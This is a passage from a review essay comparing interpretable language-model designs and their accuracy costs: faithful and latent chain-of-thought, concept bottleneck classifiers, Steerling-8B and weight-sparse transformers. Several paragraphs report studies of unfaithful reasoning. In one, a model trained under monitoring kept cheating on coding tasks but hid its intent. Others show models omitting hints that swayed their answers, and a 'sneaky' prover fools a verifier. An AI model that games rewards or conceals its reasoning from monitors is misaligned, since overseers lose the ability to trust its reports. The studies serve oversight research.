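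This method beat ordinary written reasoning on 9 of 10 benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues report relative accuracy gains of 6.3 percent on mathematical word problems, 3.4 percent on planning, 5.5 percent on questions that combine several facts and 21.4 percent on working out family relationships. (A relative gain of 6.3 percent would raise a score of 60 to about 64.) *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) helps explain these gains. It compared ways of carrying out a formal plan for solving a problem, and a conventional solver did better on average than a language model working through the plan in writing.

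The guarantee covers only the steps from program to answer. *Logic-LM* (2023), which uses the same approach for logic puzzles, describes the reasoning as faithful as long as the translation is correct. If the model had written 1948 instead of 1984, the program would have returned 1963, and the steps would have accurately shown how it reached that wrong answer.

These systems also lose accuracy during translation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that small translation errors can have severe effects and that lost information can make a problem unsolvable. The graph system of Boufouss and colleagues had similar difficulty with words such as "may" and "believes" on ANLI. Arithmetic and logic puzzles are much easier to translate, so success on them doesn't imply success on ANLI.

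A newer system, *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026), is designed to recover from bad translations. If the solver can't find a unique answer, the system loosens some logical constraints and searches for the point where the chain breaks. An answer reached this way no longer follows strictly from the original program.

### Does written reasoning raise accuracy?

Most current language models reason by writing their steps in ordinary language, a method called chain-of-thought, rather than by building proofs or writing programs for a solver. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) compared this method with answering directly and with "latent" reasoning, in which the model passes internal numbers from step to step instead of words. They fine-tuned the same small models for each method. The latent results in the table are for a method called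 CODI.

| Base model | Method | Arithmetic problems (%) | PrOntoQA (%) | ProsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Immediate answer | 16.8 | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| | Written steps | 41.6 | 99.3 | 74.2 |
| | Latent steps | 42.2 | 95.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Immediate answer | 30.1 | 99.8 | 87.8 |
| | Written steps | 59.4 | 99.6 | 95.2 |
| | Latent steps | 56.0 | 93.6 | 99.0 |

PrOntoQA and ProsQA require chaining statements about categories, like the armor example. Written steps raised accuracy on arithmetic by 25 to 29 points, but their effect on the logic tasks was mixed. *To CoT or not to CoT?* likewise found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematical and symbolic problems.

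The models that answered immediately had not been trained on worked solutions, which makes the comparison unfair. So Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained further models on identical data to answer in all three ways: immediately, with latent reasoning, and with written steps. In these models, the accuracy of immediate answers was within 0.4 points of latent reasoning on the logic tasks. Written steps were up to 7.4 points less accurate than latent reasoning on ProsQA, but 3.5 to 29.3 points more accurate on arithmetic. Readable reasoning can therefore lower accuracy on one task and raise it on another, even with the same model and training data.

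### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A useful chain of thought may still give a false account of how the model reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models often then chose A for new questions and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent on a set of 13 tasks.

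Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested more directly whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others. Replacing the reasoning with a string of full stops didn't improve accuracy over answering without reasoning, so the benefit didn't come merely from extra computing time.

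Larger models often relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. A more capable model may be able to answer an easy question without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that reasoning is most faithful when a task is hard enough for the model to need it.

The results from Dilgren and Wiegreffe's small models fit this suggestion. On the two logic datasets, models trained to write their steps needed 47 to 98 percent of those steps before their answers settled, while the latent models rarely needed any of their hidden steps. This shows that the written steps mattered, but not that they included every influence on the answer.

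In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained to reason at length leave out things that influenced their answers. They added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) therefore objects to treating written reasoning as a record of what a model "thinks".

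Training can make a model's written reasoning less complete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer disclosed the intention, so someone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

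Written reasoning only partly meets Gao and colleagues' criterion for inherent interpretability. Later words depend on earlier ones, but the model can also derive the answer directly from the question. FGLR prevents this by withholding the premise from its classifier.

### What does it cost to make reasoning clear or binding?

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy a model loses when people must be able to check its reasoning, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. On school mathematics problems, training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow. Their alternative trains three roles in turn. A small "verifier" learns to predict whether a solution is correct, a "helpful" model learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" model learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier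 accepts.

During training, the helpful model became more accurate, and people working under time pressure became better at judging its solutions. However, its accuracy rose only about half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone, so training for legibility gave up the other half of the gain in this experiment. Clear solutions also aren't necessarily faithful, because a model can write a correct and readable solution without having used it to reach its answer.

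Splitting a question into parts addresses dependence more directly. In *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a model answers simpler subquestions in separate contexts, so it can't see the whole question while answering each part. This made the reasoning considerably more faithful than ordinary written reasoning but kept only some of the accuracy gain that ordinary reasoning provides. Faithful Chain-of-Thought, by contrast, gained accuracy by making the answer depend on a program. The difference may arise because a conventional solver makes no mistakes in arithmetic or logic, while a language model can make mistakes on a subquestion and lacks the context that might help it avoid them.

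## What does interpretability cost in a general-purpose language model?

Adding named concepts to a general-purpose language model seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, as long as the model can also use information that has no name. Restricting a model to named concepts reduces accuracy more, by 0.7 to 9.5 points in one set of sentiment classifiers.

### How concepts differ from facts

A concept bottleneck gives each input a score for every item on a fixed list, such as "sports" or "company takeovers". In the simplest design, the final layer multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the results:

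score for label y = w_y,1 c_1 + w_y,2 c_2 + … + w_y,n c_n + b_y

Here c_i is the score for concept i, w_y,i is its weight for label y, and b_y is a constant. The product w_y,i c_i is the concept's contribution to the label's score, so a user can rank the concepts by how much they raised or lowered that score.

A generated fact is either true or false. For example, anyone can check against the passage whether the Toronto company bought the *Ottawa Sun* in 1988. A score of 2.3 for "company takeovers" only indicates that the concept is fairly prominent, and it would probably be the same if the purchase had happened in 1998. A language model can also write new facts for every passage, while the list of concepts is fixed. Concepts therefore suit questions about topic or tone better than the detailed comparisons in ANLI.

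### Classifiers with named concepts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built classifiers called CB-LLMs in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, giving between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset.
2. A separate model scores how similar each training text is to each concept.
3. A correction step keeps a positive score only if ChatGPT listed the concept for the text's correct class. It sets all other scores to zero.
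4. A language model learns to predict the corrected scores.
5. A final layer learns to predict the class from those scores, using as few concepts as possible.

The table compares the result with an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa-base.

| Dataset | Task | RoBERTa-base (%) | CB-LLM (%) | CB-LLM without correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 94.6 | 94.1 | 90.1 |
| Yelp Polarity | Sentiment of business reviews | 97.8 | 98.1 | 93.1 |
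| AGnews | Four news topics | 95.1 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| DBpedia | 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry | 99.2 | 99.3 | 98.3 |

With the correction step, the CB-LLM stays within 0.6 points of RoBERTa on every dataset. Without the step, it loses 0.9 to 5.0 points.

Sun and colleagues present the correction step as a way to fix wrong concept scores, but it also puts the answer into the training targets. Suppose a negative film review praises the acting, and ChatGPT listed "great acting" as a concept for positive reviews. The correction sets that concept's score to zero, even though the concept is present. The model then learns a score that partly means "great acting" and partly means "this review is positive". This is a form of leakage, and it may account for some of the accuracy the step recovers.

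The human evaluation could easily miss this problem. In one task, workers saw the texts with the highest scores for a concept and rated how well they matched its name. That would reveal a concept that scores high on many irrelevant texts, but not one that wrongly scores zero on relevant ones.

CB-LLM also has a version that writes text. According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, this version adds an unnamed pathway next to the concepts and is trained to remove concept-related information from that pathway. *Concept Layers* (2025) argues that CB-LLMs remain specific to one task and depend on another language model to supply the concepts.

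### The accuracy of concepts alone

A second classifier makes the effect on accuracy easier to see because it produces two answers. *CLMN* (Yang, 2025) predicts the sentiment of restaurant reviews using concepts such as food, service and noise, each marked positive, negative or unknown. One path uses only the concepts and applies fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A class can score only as high as its weakest condition. The other path, which gives the final answer, also uses the original features of the text.

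| Base model | Ordinary classifier (%) | Final answer (%) | Concepts alone (%) | Loss from concepts alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69.49 | 69.26 | 65.35 | 4.14 |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.21 | 71.56 | 64.68 | 6.53 |
| GPT-2 | 63.39 | 63.60 | 62.72 | 0.67 |
| LSTM (an older kind of network) | 47.54 | 47.19 | 38.08 | 9.46 |

With BERT, predicting from concepts alone loses 4.14 points, which is the fair measure of how much accuracy is lost to interpretability. Yang concludes that interpretability can come with almost no loss of accuracy, because the model's final answer is only 0.23 points below the ordinary classifier. But the final answer doesn't have to follow from the concepts. A user may see a logical rule about food and noise next to a prediction that the model made from other features of the review.

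Even that path may use more information than the concept names convey, because it represents each concept with a list of numbers rather than a single yes or no. When Yang removed the training that ties these representations to their names, the path's accuracy rose from 65.35 to 67.32 percent, but the accuracy of the concepts that serve as its explanations fell from 85.85 to 26.46 percent, worse than random guessing among three values.

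### How Steerling-8B works

A general-purpose model has to predict any word in any kind of text, so it needs more than a few hundred concepts about films or restaurants. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) addressed this with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. They work at Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models and offers Steerling-8B through its own product, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the trade-off is small.

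To create the concepts, they had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 500 million tags. They grouped similar tags, named the groups, and trained another model to label the whole training set of more than a trillion tokens. In a small test, people saw words typical of a concept and rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted them. The generated names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar but wrong concepts.

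Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns by filling in hidden tokens, and it writes text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly from left to right. Its concept layer sits between the transformer and the output layer. For each position in the text, the transformer produces a vector h, which the concept layer splits into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of the vectors for the named concepts. The second, u, is a weighted sum of the vectors for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible token y splits in the same way:

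score of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Here W_y is the output layer's vector for that token. In an invented example, the word "acquired" has a score of 5.0, with 3.0 from named concepts, 1.5 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the residual. If a concept called "corporate acquisitions" contributes 2.2 of the 3.0 from named concepts, removing it at this layer, with everything else fixed, lowers the word's score to exactly 2.8.

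The labels apply to whole passages, so the model has to learn which tokens express a concept, much as FGLR has to learn which fact decides a label. The model uses the noisy-or formula to combine the scores of individual tokens. Other parts of the training push the unknown concepts to capture what the named ones miss, without repeating the same information.

The residual makes this a much looser bottleneck than FGLR's list of facts. Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to the original vector, and the output layer can use everything the transformer computed. Randomly dropping the residual during training discourages the model from relying on it, but doesn't prevent the model from doing so. The residual therefore acts as a side channel around the concepts, like those in the survey by Gao and colleagues.

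### Five conditions for interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions:

- Nativeness: the concepts take part in computing the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts how much the output will change when someone alters a concept, within a set tolerance.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for such changes, so its response isn't just a reaction to unfamiliar input.
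- Interpretation: each concept's name and description accurately describe what the concept encodes.
- Coverage: the concepts account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The additive layer satisfies nativeness by design, and it satisfies agreement exactly for changes made at that layer. Interpretation and coverage still need evidence. In an example from the paper, a "sports" concept might also encode gender. The explanation would still correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but the concept's name would mislead the user. The definition also sets no minimum for coverage, so a model with low coverage could qualify.

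The conditions also apply only to particular explanations, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. A user can see that "corporate acquisitions" raised a word's score, but not why the 32 transformer layers activated that concept. FGLR's fact labels have the same limitation.

### The controlled comparison

To measure how the concept layer affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. One ordinary family predicted text from left to right and another used diffusion, while the other two added the concept layer to these designs. All four used the same data and optimiser, and their compute budgets included the extra computation for the concept layer. This is the language-model equivalent of comparing a fact-based model with its full-text twin.

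For each family, they chose four compute budgets and trained four to six sizes of model at each one. They then fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each budget, where loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text:

lowest loss = a × C^α

C is the amount of compute, and a more negative α means loss falls faster as compute grows. A second fit estimated the minimum that loss would approach with unlimited parameters and data.

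| Family | Exponent α | Estimated floor | 90% interval for the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | −0.060 | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Left to right, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability adds "a small, fixed" offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale. Their fits show no sign of such growth. With each tenfold increase in compute, the concept models' loss falls about 2 percent further than that of ordinary models for left-to-right prediction, and about 4 percent further for diffusion.

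The word "fixed" is harder to justify, because a difference in exponents means the gap between the two curves changes with compute. Madsen and colleagues also give a reason not to trust the steeper slopes. The concept layer holds about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest concept models, compared with about 4 percent in Steerling-8B. This makes the smallest models unusually inefficient and exaggerates the improvement at larger sizes. The floors are too uncertain to settle the question, since the intervals for models with and without concepts overlap.

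The compute budgets that Madsen and colleagues list also span a factor of only about 50, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, rather than the three orders of magnitude given in the paper's summary. The budgets for ordinary and concept models overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰, a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the comparison.

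The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This shows that small concept models can be used to predict the loss of a large one fairly well. It doesn't show how an ordinary model would have done with the same data and compute, because finding that out requires training one.

### Comparison with other language models

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, all released by early 2025 and trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on a different set of six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

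| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Average of the other models | 57.8 | 45.4 |

The base version scores 6.2 points below the average of the other models, a relative gap of about 11 percent, which Madsen and colleagues round to 10. The instruction version scores 11.8 points lower, a relative gap of 26 percent.

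Neither gap measures how much interpretability reduces accuracy, because the models differ in data, compute and training methods as well as in the concept layer. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses came from mistakes unrelated to concepts. Late in the first stage of training, the schedule hid up to about 80 percent of the tokens on average, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained too little mathematics and code. A second stage with 150 billion more tokens raised the MMLU score by 17 points and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0 to 44.4 percent.

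This extra mathematics training also skews the comparison with the older models in Steerling-8B's favor. It beats LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B on the overall average mainly because of the two mathematics benchmarks. On the other five, it averages 61.8 percent, compared with 64.0 for LLaMA 2 and 64.3 for DeepSeek. LLaDA, another diffusion model, is the closest match in design. It scores 10.2 points higher than Steerling-8B on the full set, but it has no concept layer and used more compute.

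### How much of the output comes from named concepts?

Madsen and colleagues measure how much the concept layer contributes to a token's score with this ratio:

concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Each term is the size of one part of the score, ignoring its sign. The average was 0.876 for the base version of Steerling-8B and 0.893 for the instruction version. The residual therefore supplied about 12 percent of the total in the base version by this measure.

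The ratio combines named and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output a reader could explain with the names. It would be 0.88 if named concepts supplied 70 percent of a score and unknown ones 18 percent, or if those shares were reversed. The ratio rose with compute in the scaling experiments, but this doesn't mean that named concepts contributed a larger share in larger models.

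Ignoring signs can also make the concepts look more important than they are. Suppose named concepts add 4 points to a word's score, unknown concepts subtract 3.5 and the residual adds 1. The ratio is 7.5 / 8.5, or 0.88, although the concepts together contribute only 0.5 of the final 1.5 points.

A smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, gives a better idea of how much the residual matters. When Madsen and colleagues removed it, forcing every prediction through the named and unknown concepts, accuracy on HellaSwag fell from about 36 to 31 percent. HellaSwag asks a model to choose among four endings for a passage, so guessing gives 25 percent, and the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. The researchers judged this loss too large and kept the residual in Steerling-8B. The result is closer to the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy measured for facts and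 graphs, but it probably understates how much accuracy would be lost by using named concepts alone, since the model could still use about 100,000 unknown ones.

Other measures show that the named concepts are meaningful, but not that they are complete. A language model rated how well the words that each concept promotes match its name, and gave Steerling-8B an average of 3.77 out of 5. The error in detecting concepts is only 0.002, but it is averaged over more than 33,000 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage, so a model can keep it low just by correctly identifying the absent ones. During instruction training, the penalty that measures overlap between named and unknown concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86.

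Users can also change the text by strengthening a concept. Madsen and colleagues tested 72 concepts and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2. In a late checkpoint from the first stage of training, strengthening a concept made it more prominent than asking for it in a prompt (1.07 compared with 0.91), but the writing was worse (0.97 compared with 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. After the second stage, which included training for this kind of control, the ratings rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for the writing. The concepts therefore influence the output, but using them to control it lowers the quality of the text.

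Guide Labs has released the model, so outside researchers could test how much it relies on named concepts by removing the unknown concepts and the residual and measuring the drop in accuracy. The model was trained to work without the residual but not without the unknown concepts, so the drop might partly reflect that lack of training. Retraining a small model with only named concepts would be a fairer test.

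### Making the network itself easier to read

Another approach leaves out named concepts and simplifies the network's internal connections. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which makes it easier to follow what the network does.

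They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its predictions accurate. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. Later in the network, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The researchers confirmed that a circuit mattered by removing only that circuit, which severely reduced performance on the task.

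Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake. One model tracked how deeply a Python list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a longer list would dilute the signal and make the model choose the wrong closing brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting behaviour they had not yet seen is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a convincing description would be.

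Sparse models need far more compute than ordinary models to reach the same loss. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss. However, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call these models extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

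Interpreting the circuits also takes time. The researchers explained three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. That could eventually let researchers explain a network without studying each task separately.

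To avoid replacing existing models, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with layers that translate between the two. The ordinary model keeps its accuracy, and researchers study the sparse one. Early results are promising, but the explanation describes a substitute for the model people use, so Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes after the fact also applies here.
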